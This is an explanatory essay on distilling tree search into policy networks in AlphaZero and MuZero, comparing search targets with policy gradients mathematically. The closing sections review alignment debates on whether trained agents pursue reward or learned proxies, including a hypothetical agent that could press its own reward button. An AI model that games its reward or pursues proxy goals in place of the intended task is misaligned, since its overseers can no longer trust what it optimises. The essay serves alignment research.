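# Distilling tree search into policy networks, and what the distilled policy comes to value

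## How a tree search becomes training data for a network

Expert iteration is a method of reinforcement learning in which a program chooses its moves by searching through possible futures, and a neural network learns to reproduce those choices. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, learns this way, as does its successor MuZero, which also plays Atari video games. The search ranks moves by the results it predicts, whereas the network learns from the finished ranking. This raises the question of whether a network that copies a planner's choices also acquires the planner's aim, or only habits that served that aim during training.

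An agent has an aim, in the sense used here, if it engages in outcome pursuit, which means choosing actions because of their predicted results, so that its choices change when the worth of those results changes. Whether a network does this depends partly on what is in its training data, which the search produces.

### The vocabulary, on a Hex board

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the north and south edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White wins by connecting the west and east edges.

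A state is a position together with the player whose turn it is, and an action is a legal move. A reward is a score the environment gives for what happens. Hex has only one reward, given at the end of the game, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, which in Hex is the result of the game. A policy gives a probability for each available action in a state. The value of a state is the average return that a given policy obtains from there, so if a policy wins 70 percent of the time from a position, that position has a value of 0.4 (0.7 minus 0.3). The same position can have a higher value under a stronger policy.

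Model-free training is reinforcement learning from sampled experience alone, without using a model to look ahead. REINFORCE, an early algorithm of this kind, works roughly as follows on a board game. The network plays a game, and training then makes every move by the winning side a little more probable and every move by the losing side a little less probable. A good move in a lost game becomes less probable along with the blunders, and only the average over many games separates them. Deciding which actions or computations to strengthen, given the outcome, is the problem of credit assignment.

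A planner has a model of the environment, which in a board game can be the rules, and can use it to try out moves before making one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) describes the classical design of game programs, which Alan Turing proposed in 1952, as a search function that simulates look-ahead and an evaluation function that gives a position a numeric score. AlphaZero keeps this design. Its evaluation function is a value network, which predicts the eventual return from a state. It adds a policy network, which gives a probability for each action available in a state.

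### One simulation of the search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores possible futures one simulation at a time, building a tree whose root is the present position and whose branches are moves. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the version used by AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each move a from a position s, the tree stores a visit count N(s,a), a mean value Q(s,a) over the simulations that have passed through the move, and a prior P(s,a), which is the policy network's probability for the move. Each simulation consists of selection, expansion, evaluation and backup.

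In selection, the search starts at the root and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it leaves the tree. The score comes from the PUCT formula, which Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Gradient Search*, give in a simple form:

score(a) = Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the position. The term Q favours moves that have turned out well in the simulations so far. The other term is a bonus that is larger for moves the policy network rates highly and shrinks as the search visits a move more often. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms.

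Expansion adds the new position to the tree. The policy network supplies priors for the moves from that position, and in the evaluation step the value network supplies a single number for the position. If the simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses the score given by the rules instead of a prediction, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) explain in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

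Backup passes the value up the path to the root. Each move along the path gains one visit, and its Q becomes the mean of all the values passed back through it, with the sign reversed at alternate levels because a good position for one player is bad for the other. Older chess programs instead assume the best reply at every level and pass up a single minimax score. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel over a large subtree, whereas minimax carries the largest error to the root.

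### A root worked by hand

Suppose a Hex player is choosing among three moves, A, B and C, and the policy network gives them priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. We set c to 1 and the Q of any unvisited move to 0. Evaluating the root counts as its first visit, so N(s) starts at 1. All values are from the viewpoint of the player to move, and the returned values are invented for the example.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value returned | New Q of that move |
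|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.14 | A | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.17 | B | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 | B | +0.50 | +0.45 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.22 | B | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| 6 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.24 | B | +0.40 | +0.40 |

The first two simulations go to A because of the prior. The second goes one move deeper, reaches a strong reply by the opponent and returns a value of −0.30, which pulls the mean for A below zero. The search then turns to B and stays there because the values are good. If the search stops after six simulations, A has two visits, B has four and C has none. Dividing these counts by six gives 0.33 for A, 0.67 for B and 0 for C. This distribution over actions is the search target, which the policy network must learn to match.

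Move C gets a target of zero even though no simulation examined it. Its low prior kept it out of a short search, and training on this target pushes the prior lower still. To guard against this, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training, and it runs 800 simulations per move, so a move like C would normally receive some visits. Even so, a search target reflects both the search's findings and the policy network's existing priors. MCTS converges on optimal play as the number of simulations grows without limit, but at 800 simulations its results still depend heavily on the two networks.

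### From search to training data

Anthony and colleagues call the search the expert and the network the apprentice. In each round, the current apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert searches from each position and records a target. A new apprentice learns to predict these targets, and its policy guides the search in the next round, which makes the expert stronger. Ordinary imitation learning uses a fixed expert, which limits how well the apprentice can play, but here that limit rises each round as the expert improves.

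They compared two kinds of training target, both taken from searches of 10,000 simulations: the single move that the search selected and the full distribution of visits. Networks trained on the two targets predicted the selected move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0 and 47.7 percent respectively, but the network trained on visit counts played better by about 50 Elo points (Elo is the rating scale of competitive chess). They attribute this to visit counts reflecting how much worse one move is than another. When two moves are of similar strength, the search divides its visits between them, and training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them, so the network can concentrate on being accurate in positions where the choice matters. The target therefore conveys something about how the moves compare, but only through visit frequencies, without the predicted results or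 the lines of play that led to them.

A network trained to imitate a tree search can come close to the search's playing strength. After further rounds of imitation, one network playing without search won 87 of 162 games against the plain MCTS it had learned from. That MCTS used no neural network and judged positions by playing random moves to the end of the game, so the result makes the network look stronger than it is.

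AlphaZero follows the same scheme on a larger scale, but the search chooses the moves for both sides in its training games. In the Hex work, the apprentice chose them. A distilled policy is the policy network trained on search targets and used without search. It makes mistakes that the search would have avoided, and these can lead it into unfamiliar positions that are rare in games played by the search. Anthony and colleagues gave this as a reason for letting the apprentice sample positions.

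Each position in an AlphaZero training game yields a search target π and, once the game is over, a result z of −1, 0 or +1 for the player to move. The network outputs move probabilities p and a value v, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

together with a small penalty on large weights. The squared error pulls the predicted value towards the result of the game. The sum over moves is the cross-entropy between the search target and the network's probabilities, which is smallest when the two distributions agree. In the worked example the cross-entropy is 0.97 with the old priors, and it would fall to 0.64 if the network matched the target exactly.

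Suppose the player chose B and lost. The result z is −1, and if the value network had rated the position at +0.2, its squared error is 1.44 and its estimate moves down. The policy target does not change. Training still raises the probability of B from 0.3 towards 0.67, because B received most of the visits. REINFORCE, given the same game, would have made B less probable. In AlphaZero, the result affects the policy indirectly, by changing the value network, which changes how later searches distribute their visits, and those visits become new policy targets. Where the two networks share weights, the value update also changes the policy somewhat directly. AlphaZero thus assigns credit to a move by comparing it with the alternatives at the time of the decision, and the visit counts approximately solve a policy-optimisation problem in which the search's own value estimates serve as the reward.

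The full system combines the policy and value networks with the search that uses them when the agent acts, and its strength can differ greatly from that of the distilled policy alone. In the AlphaGo Zero tests, Silver and colleagues rated the network without search at 3,055 Elo and the full system at 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point advantage corresponds to a 75 percent chance of winning. Evidence about the goals of one is therefore only weak evidence about the goals of the other, and much of the public record, including AlphaZero's matches against other programs, concerns the full system.

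### What MuZero changes

AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator of its game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, which learns the model it searches with. One learned function turns the observations so far into a hidden state, a list of numbers internal to the network. A second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a hypothetical action and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A third produces the policy and the value from a hidden state. The search runs as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next and doesn't use the real rules below the root.

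Training unrolls this model for five steps along a recorded stretch of play and corrects its predictions of policy, value and reward at each step. The model's hidden states only have to preserve what helps predict those three quantities, and need not describe the board or the screen. A fact about the world that never affected reward or good play in training may therefore be missing from the model.

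The treatment of rewards and values depends on the game. In Go, chess and shogi the value network still learns from the final result, and training leaves out the loss for predicted reward because there are no rewards before the end. In Atari, where points arrive throughout and an episode can last half an hour, the value target combines the next n observed rewards u with the estimate ν of a later search:

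zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Training the value network partly on a later search's estimate is bootstrapping, which means learning a prediction partly from another prediction. The discount γ, which makes later rewards count for less, is 0.997, and n is 10, so the later search's estimate has a weight of 0.997 to the tenth power, or about 0.97. In a game with sparse points, most of the target can therefore come from the system's own predictions. An error in the value network can pass through the search into the next round of value targets, and only observed rewards correct it.

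A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches old positions again with the latest network and uses the new result as the policy target in 80 percent of updates. The policy's training signal for a past decision can therefore change without the agent playing another move.

### Where a preference could sit

Three parts of such a system could hold a preference for some results over others. The reward, or the rules that score a finished game, is the standard the designers chose. The value network learns to estimate how well things will go by that standard, and it may rely on a proxy, a feature that accompanied reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. The policy network tends to choose some actions over others. All three can influence the move during a search, but only the policy network's tendencies remain in the distilled policy.

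If someone reversed the rule of Hex after training, so that the player who completes a chain loses, AlphaZero would adapt only near the end of a game. There, its simulations reach finished positions, the simulator scores completed chains at −1, and the search avoids them. Early in a game, almost every simulation ends with an estimate from the value network, which still rates a strong chain highly, so the full system would keep building the chain that will lose it the game. MuZero would not adapt even near the end. Schrittwieser and colleagues have it use the predicted value at every node in the tree, including positions where the game is over, so the new rule cannot affect the search until training resumes.

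The distilled policy would also play on as before, but its behaviour is harder to interpret. Its input is the board, which looks the same under either rule. A network that merely repeats good moves would carry on unchanged, and so would one that internally works out how to win under the old rule. A test of whether the policy pursues outcomes must therefore let it detect that the value of an outcome has changed.

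The value and policy networks are also less separate than their names suggest, since from AlphaGo Zero onwards they are a single network with two outputs. In the AlphaGo Zero experiments, merging the networks made move prediction slightly less accurate, but it reduced the error in predicted results and added around 600 Elo points to playing strength. Silver and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to a common representation that serves both purposes. Whatever the shared layers compute about who is winning is available to the output that picks moves. Whether that output uses it depends on the network's internal workings and can't be determined from the training loss.

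Shard theory, an account by alignment researchers of how training gives rise to goals, uses "values" to mean learned influences on decisions rather than predicted returns. Each influence, called a shard, is active in the kinds of context in which training reinforced it. A Hex network might have one shard that raises the probability of closing a gap when a chain is nearly complete, and another that favours blocking when the opponent's chain nears an edge. Neither has to represent winning. The reward helped produce them, through the search and its visit counts, but on this account they need not be about the reward, and the policy's choice in an unfamiliar position depends on which shards the position activates and how strongly each affects the decision.

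## What the search target rewards, in mathematical terms

Expert iteration and policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE both raise the probability of some moves and lower that of others. Their update formulas are similar, and the main difference is the source of their information about consequences.

### Visit counts as the solution to an optimisation problem

The PUCT formula began as a hand-made rule. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that the visit counts it produces approximate the policy y that maximises

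q·y − λ KL(π, y)

Here π is the policy network's output for the position, also called the prior, and q lists the search's value for each move. The product q·y is the average search value of a move drawn from y. KL(π, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) log(π(a)/y(a)), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty for departing from the prior.

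The solution takes a few lines. The parts of the objective that depend on y are Σ q(a)y(a) + λ Σ π(a) log y(a), and the probabilities in y must sum to 1. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one move to another cannot raise the total, so the derivative with respect to y(a) must be the same for every move. If α stands for that common value, then

q(a) + λπ(a)/y(a) = α, and therefore y(a) = λπ(a)/(α − q(a))

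The value of α has to exceed the highest q and make the probabilities sum to 1. Exactly one number does both, because the sum falls steadily from infinity towards zero as α rises.

The expression q(a) + λπ(a)/y(a) is, up to a small correction, the PUCT score of a move whose share of the visits is y(a). Frankston and Howard (2026) point out in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* that the solution is therefore the policy that gives all moves equal scores. Each visit goes to the move with the highest score and shrinks its bonus, so the scores converge and the visit shares approach the solution. Grill and colleagues prove that, if the search values stay fixed, no share differs from the solution by more than (k − 1)/(k + N) after N simulations over k moves. (They add one visit per move to avoid dividing by zero.) With 30 moves and 800 simulations, the bound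 is 0.035.

In AlphaZero, λ equals c√N/(k + N), which falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. As the search gets longer, the policy therefore moves from the prior toward the search values. In the Hex example, after six simulations, moves A, B and C have values of −0.10, +0.40 and 0, and λ is 0.27. The exact solution is 0.26 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.05 for C, while the visit counts give 0.33, 0.67 and 0. The counts are close to the exact solution for A and B, which the search visited, but they give C zero probability, while the exact solution gives it half its prior.

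### The same numbers under a policy gradient

Suppose there are two moves with priors of 0.8 and 0.2 and search values of 0.2 and 0.6, and that λ is 0.2, which PUCT with c = 1 reaches after about 21 simulations. The condition on α is

0.16/(α − 0.2) + 0.04/(α − 0.6) = 1

which gives α ≈ 0.661 and a target of about 0.35 and 0.65. The average search value rises from 0.28 under the prior to 0.46 under the target.

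A network outputs logits, unrestricted numbers that the softmax function converts into probabilities. With a cross-entropy loss, a training step changes each logit by the target probability minus the current probability, multiplied by the learning rate. That difference is +0.45 for the second move and −0.45 for the first.

A policy gradient uses a move's advantage, A(a), which is the move's value minus the policy's average value. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) includes a short proof that the expected step on a move's logit is π(a)A(a). For the second move this is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.28) = 0.064, and for the first it is −0.064. Each step has the same direction as before and is a seventh of the size.

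The ratio of seven means little by itself, since a higher learning rate would remove it. The two steps also respond differently to the gap between the moves' values. If the values were 0.20 and 0.24, the policy gradient's step would shrink tenfold, to 0.0064. The search target depends on the size of the gap relative to λ, so a search of about 2,500 simulations, which lowers λ to 0.02, would still produce a target of 0.65 and a step of 0.45. Long searches therefore train firm preferences between moves that are almost equally good, and a distilled policy's confidence in a move doesn't reliably indicate how much the choice matters.

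With three or more moves, the search target and the policy gradient can also push the same move in opposite directions. In the solution, y(a) exceeds π(a) only when q(a) is greater than α − λ, which equals q·y, the average search value of the target policy. The search target therefore raises the probability of moves that beat the improved policy's average, whereas a policy gradient raises the logits of moves that beat the present policy's average. With priors of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and λ again at 0.2, the present policy averages 0.36 and the improved policy averages 0.65. The middle move's value of 0.4 lies between these averages, so the policy gradient raises its logit by 0.008, while the search target cuts its probability from 0.20 to 0.09. The policy gradient would also lower the middle move's logit later, once the policy's average had passed 0.4.

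A policy gradient can itself be read as imitation. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) proved that when all values are positive, the policy gradient takes one step towards an improved policy proportional to q(a)π(a), with a weight equal to the current policy's average value. In the two-move example, the improved policy is 0.57 and 0.43. The second move's gap from its prior is 0.229, and multiplying that by the average value of 0.28 gives 0.064 again.

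Some model-free algorithms have a target very like AlphaZero's. One of them, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), moves towards a policy proportional to π(a)exp(q(a)/λ), as formulated in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021). In the two-move example, this also gives 0.35 and 0.65. Grill and colleagues interpret AlphaZero as an approximate version of this kind of policy optimisation, with q coming from a tree search instead of observed returns or a learned estimate. On that reading, any special tendency of search-trained policies to pursue outcomes would have to come from the search values, because the form of the update is not unique to search.

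### What one game teaches

The policy gradient's step of 0.064 is an average over many games. Suppose the values in the two-move example are averages of wins (+1) and losses (−1), so that the first move wins 60 percent of the time and the second 80 percent. In any one game the agent plays one move and sees one result. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) gives the step from that game. The logit of the played move changes by (1 − π)A and the logit of each other move changes by −πA, where π is the probability of the move whose logit is changing and A is the result minus the average of 0.28.

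| Move played | Result | Share of games | A | Step on the second move's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Win | 48% | +0.72 | −0.14 |
| First | Loss | 32% | −1.28 | +0.26 |
| Second | Win | 16% | +0.72 | +0.58 |
| Second | Loss | 4% | −1.28 | −1.02 |

The second move is better, yet 52 percent of games lower its logit. The average step raises it only because the steps that raise it are larger than those that lower it.

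A search examines both moves before the agent plays either, and if its values are accurate, every update favours the better one. But Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search*, note that a neural network's evaluations cannot be assumed to be unbiased or independent of one another. If the value network overrates positions with an exposed king, for example, the search carries that mistake into every target for such positions, and more simulations may not remove it. The policy can then learn a mistaken preference quickly and consistently.

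### Which moves and positions receive credit

A policy gradient provides information about a move's outcome only when the policy plays that move. The logits of the other moves shift too, but the shift carries no information about where those moves would have led. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), a study of chess networks that play without search, explains that if a move's probability falls to zero, its reward is never observed again and no later update can raise that probability.

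In AlphaZero, training can raise the probability of a move that the program didn't play. If a knight sacrifice receives 30 percent of the search visits, training pulls the network's probability for it towards 30 percent. The cross-entropy loss also becomes very large if the network gives almost no probability to a move that the search often visited. Miłosz and colleagues argue that a network trained this way therefore keeps several promising moves in its distribution. The distilled policy can give the sacrifice substantial probability and still rank a quieter move above it.

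Each position also has its own target. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that the program can record this target as soon as the search ends. In a sixty-move game, plain REINFORCE gets one result to share among sixty decisions, while AlphaZero also gets sixty separate comparisons of the available moves.

A policy gradient weights each position by how often the current policy reaches it, as a lemma in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows. AlphaZero instead weights each position by how often the search reaches it, so a distilled policy meets unfamiliar positions when it plays alone.

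### How later consequences reach an earlier move

The policy loss for a whole game is a sum of cross-entropies, one for each position. The term for move 10 compares the network's output with the search target at that move. This term does not change if the network would blunder at move 12 and lose the game. A move's long-run consequences affect its target only through the search values.

Ghosh and colleagues observe that the policy gradient also treats each position separately once the values are given. However, its values are the returns that the current policy obtains, which are reduced by that policy's later mistakes. Search values assume different later moves, because the search favours good moves deeper in the tree as well as at the root.

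Frankston and Howard illustrate the difference with a one-player game. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left scores −3 and right scores 2. An untrained policy that chooses left or right with equal probability each time averages 0.25. With about 1,000 simulations, their search settles on the 2 at the second choice, so it estimates that going right first is worth 1.98 and gives that move a target probability of 98.4 percent.

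A policy gradient applied to the untrained policy would at first do the opposite and make going right less likely, because going right is worth −0.5 on average to a player who then chooses at random. The probability of going right would begin to rise only once the policy had learned to pick the 2 more than 80 percent of the time. If a network imitates the search but learns the first choice before the second, it goes right 98.4 percent of the time and then chooses at random, and its average score drops from 0.25 to −0.48.

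Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) proved in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that moving a policy only part of the way towards one that looks several steps ahead can make it worse, even when all the values are exact. A partial move towards a policy that looks one step ahead always improves it, unless it is already optimal. In their tightrope example, a confident walker should step onto the rope, but someone who has only half learned to be confident is better off staying on the ground.

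The full system searches again when it reaches the second choice, which gives it some protection against this problem that the distilled policy lacks. Miłosz and colleagues therefore call visit counts a "noisy proxy" for the move that gives the best chance of winning without search. The mismatch may be small in a mature network. When they further trained a strong chess network, originally trained on search targets, by self-play reinforcement learning without search, its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles rose from 77 to 81 percent, but its playing strength stayed level or improved only slightly.

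A search target is based on the outcomes a player could expect if it kept searching. A distilled policy may therefore come to prefer sharp positions that are good only with accurate play, even if it can't play that accurately itself. An observer might mistake this for a taste for risk, when the policy has copied a choice that was sound for a stronger player.

### When imitating the search improves the policy

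Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, state what a search has to achieve if training on it is to help. Writing π′ for the policy that the search produces, the condition is

Σ π′(a)q(a) ≥ Σ π(a)q(a)

In words, the new policy must have at least as high an average value as the old one. The exact solution y always satisfies this on the search's own values, because y = π would score q·π with no penalty, and the best y must score at least as much after its penalty is subtracted.

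Visit counts carry no such guarantee. In one example from the Gumbel paper, three moves have values of 0, 0 and 1 and priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the policy averages 0.2. A program that examines only the two most probable moves and picks the better one gets 0. With c = 1 and no added noise, PUCT also misses the third move in its first three simulations, which go to the first move, the second and the first again. Training on those counts would push the network's probability for the only good move toward zero, although a fourth simulation would have found it. AlphaZero's root noise makes such omissions less likely, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that it can also make an already optimal policy worse.

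The first of two proposed repairs changes which moves the search examines. The program adds an independent random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each move's logit. The move with the highest total is a random draw from π. The program keeps the n moves with the highest totals, evaluates them, adds a bonus that increases with q to each total, and picks the move with the highest new total. Another move can replace the original draw only if it has a higher q, so the choice is never worse than sampling from π, provided the values are correct.

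The second repair changes the training target. A move that the search never visited receives the policy's average value instead of a target of zero, and the network then raises or lowers each logit according to these completed values. In the three-move example, if the search visits only the two worthless moves, they receive values of zero and the third receives 0.2. If the bonus is five times the value, the third move's probability doubles from 0.20 to about 0.40 because the other two have lower values, even though the search never evaluated it.

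The practical effect shrinks as the number of simulations grows. On a 9×9 Go board, ordinary MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version performed about as well as the original or slightly better. When Grill and colleagues replaced visit counts with the exact solution y, performance on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man improved greatly at five simulations but only marginally at 50. At AlphaZero's 800 simulations, failures of this kind should be uncommon in games with a few dozen moves per position.

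In 2026, Frankston and Howard computed the exact solution at every position in the tree, working back from the leaves to the root, and allocated simulations according to the priors. Their search can evaluate positions in large batches, and in Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello it trained networks of equal quality in about a third of the time. The particle search of Oren and colleagues samples many lines in parallel from a similar improved policy. They also caution that a policy can improve according to the search's approximate values without improving in the real environment, which applies to all these methods. If the value network gives high values to a proxy rather than to winning, the policy can satisfy the improvement condition at every step while getting better at pursuing the proxy.

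### What a network needs in order to match the target

A search target summarises the consequences of every move the search examined, at best with much less noise than the result of a game. But it omits the predicted results, so very different positions can share a target. Adding the same amount to every q leaves y unchanged, because α rises by that amount too. A favourable position with values of 0.2 and 0.6 therefore produces the same target as an unfavourable one with values of −0.8 and −0.4, given the same prior. The policy loss can also treat a quick checkmate and a long endgame win the same.

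Two networks that both output 0.35 and 0.65 in the earlier example have the same policy loss, even if they compute those outputs differently. One might represent the positions that each move leads to and compare them, while the other might recognise a pattern on the board that usually goes with the second move.

There is still reason to expect the network to compute some consequences of its moves. It can't memorise every chess position, and in tactical positions a small change on the board can reverse which move is best. A network that relies on simple patterns will therefore miss many targets that one with some look-ahead could match. Policy-gradient training also favours look-ahead, because look-ahead raises returns. The search target gives a cleaner signal in each position, so it might produce look-ahead sooner or more reliably, but the equations don't guarantee this.

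Even a network with look-ahead might keep calculating how to win under the old rule after the rule changes, as in the reversed Hex example. AlphaZero's scoring rule is the same in every training game, so the loss never rewards the ability to re-evaluate an outcome. Training on several scoring rules, with the current rule visible in the input, would at least penalise a network that ignored the rule, though a network could still avoid this penalty by learning a separate set of habits for each rule.

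## The argument over what such a system is trying to achieve

The training equations don't settle what a system like AlphaZero is trying to achieve, and alignment researchers have argued about it for years, mostly in forum posts and comments. The exchanges are hard to follow because some participants are discussing the full system, which searches before every move, while others are discussing a trained network on its own. "Reward" can also mean either the number that drives training or the result for which that number is given.

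### Reward as something that shapes a network

Alex Turner, one of the researchers who developed shard theory, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning does not in general produce agents whose main goal is reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains an agent to put rubbish in a bin, pressing a button to reward it each time it does. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the agent to recognise rubbish and carry it to the bin. The agent later learns that the button causes the reward, and it could press the button itself. Turner asks why it would, when training has strengthened computations about rubbish and none about the button.

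One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually select for agents that aim at reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all score the same. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people do not make that their aim. So we cannot infer that an agent pursues reward from the fact that it was selected for reward. Nor can we infer that it will pursue the task, since pursuing red objects would have earned the same reward. What the agent pursues must depend on something other than its score, such as which computations the network happened to develop first.

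Another reply cites theorems showing that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges on the policy with the highest reward. Turner's example is value iteration, which keeps a table of values for all states and repeatedly updates each value from those of neighbouring states. A person who learned this way would eventually travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug, even if they had never tried it. People do not behave like this, and Turner's explanation is that the theorems need conditions that real learners do not meet. One condition is that the agent tries every action at least once, but an agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

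In a board game, trying a disastrous move in simulation does no harm, and AlphaZero's search passes results back to earlier moves much as value iteration does. In September 2023 Turner added a note saying that his post addresses model-free policy gradient methods, including REINFORCE and its widely used later relative PPO. The original post was less definite. In a list of anticipated questions, he wrote that he had also considered a few model-based designs, that the key lessons seemed to apply to them, and that the design would substantially affect which values an agent develops. He also allowed that some algorithm might train true reward optimisers.

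### Whether AlphaZero is an exception

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, thinks planning systems are far too important to leave out. In a discussion under *non myopia stories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he quoted Turner as conceding that model-based algorithms do optimise the reward. He added that a model-based algorithm will learn to optimise for reward if an outer training process can adjust it.

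Turner replied that he had been talking about other algorithms. He agrees that a tree search optimises reward if it scores the end of each line with the actual reward, because the choice then depends mostly on an explicit search using an explicit criterion. But AlphaZero's search relies mainly on a learned evaluator, and Turner thinks the combined system may pursue something that was only correlated with reward in the past, such as winning, capturing pieces, or something stranger.

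Gwern's answer was that the network is only a cache for the search. A cache stores results that would be slow to work out again, and adding one to a program does not change which function the program computes. If the search ran long enough, it would follow every line of play to the end of the game, where the rules determine the score, and errors in the network's estimates would no longer matter. Even a much shorter search overrides crude proxies such as capturing pieces, because it rejects a capture when it finds that the capture loses. The network also learns its estimates from the results of games, and further training corrects them.

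He supported this by noting that such Go programs are known to play without regard to the margin of victory. This is good evidence that they don't simply accumulate territory. But it can't distinguish his view from Turner's, because the reward in Go is for winning, so a program that pursues wins makes the same moves as one that pursues reward.

Treating the value network as a harmless cache also assumes that each stored entry equals what the function would have returned. But the network generalises from similar positions to supply entries for positions that no search has ever worked out. If an entry is wrong and the search does not recompute it, the program is no longer computing the same function. The disagreement therefore depends on how much a real search recomputes.

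### How much of the game a search can check

In a chess position with 30 legal moves for each side, the next two moves can be played in 900 ways, more than 800 simulations could cover. The search is selective, but even if it considered only three moves at every turn, 800 simulations, each adding one position, would cover everything to a depth of only five moves and about 60 percent of the sixth. Each further move of depth triples the number of new positions. Searching to the end of an 80-move game (counting each side's moves separately), still considering three moves per turn, would take about 10³⁸ positions.

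Earlier versions of AlphaGo combined the value network with rollouts, which are fast games played from a position to the finish. These gave the search a noisy sample of real results, even in the opening. AlphaGo Zero dropped rollouts, so it and its successors have only the network's estimate at that stage. Some descriptions wrongly say that AlphaGo Zero plays each simulation out to the end. The forum user fig, in *fig s shortform*, traced this error by comparing one such description with the original paper and a standard textbook.

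Because the search averages what comes back from its simulations, its value for a move can be split into two parts:

Q = f·r + (1 − f)·v

Here f is the share of simulations through the move that reach a finished game, r is the average result of those games, and v is the value network's average estimate for the rest. Suppose the network rates move A at +0.6 because it preserves some feature that usually goes with winning, but the finished games through A average only +0.1. Move B is worth +0.3 on both measures. The search chooses A as long as 0.1f + 0.6(1 − f) is above 0.3, so it switches to B only when more than 60 percent of the simulations through A finish the game. In the opening, f is zero or very close to it, so the search chooses A.

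Search corrects many errors before a line reaches a real result. If the network's evaluation misses an undefended piece but registers the loss once the piece is captured, a search two moves deep corrects the mistake. Search removes an error when the network's evaluation improves further down the line, but an error repeated in the same way at every depth remains until the line reaches a real result. For a trained system with fixed weights, Gwern's account therefore fits endgames and short tactics, while Turner's fits long-term judgements, which no line in the tree runs far enough to check.

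Training can also lead to convergence. Results of self-play games correct the value network's estimates for positions that recur, and after millions of games its estimates for ordinary positions probably follow the chance of winning closely. But a position has to occur before a result can correct its estimate. Unfamiliar positions have seldom or never occurred, so Turner's point about exploration still applies, even though mistakes in simulation do no harm.

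Gwern's premise that deeper search converges on true reward fails for MuZero at any search budget. MuZero searches inside a learned model, so even an unlimited search would find the best plan according to that model. In Atari games, the search sums the predicted rewards along a line of play and adds a discounted estimate of everything that follows. With a discount of 0.997 per step, that estimate keeps more than half its weight until the line is 231 steps long, and the rewards before it are also predictions. Only training can make these predictions match the real scores. The premise holds for a planner that has the real rules, or a model that happens to be accurate wherever the search goes.

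### The learned value function as the planner's goal

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on brain-like designs for AI, argues that an agent of this kind plans for high learned value. When it imagines a possible future, it usually evaluates that future with its learned value function rather than the reward function, except in cases such as a board game that is about to end. Byrnes expects the same of far more capable planners. One of them might, for example, consider whether to invent a new microscope from a half-formed idea. He can't see how anyone would build an external reward function that could score such an abstract plan, whereas a value function that works on the agent's own concepts could easily do so.

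Byrnes says the algorithm and the environment determine whether the value function will approach the reward function's output given enough time. In a changing world with an enormous number of possible actions, many of them irreversible, no agent can explore enough to guarantee this.

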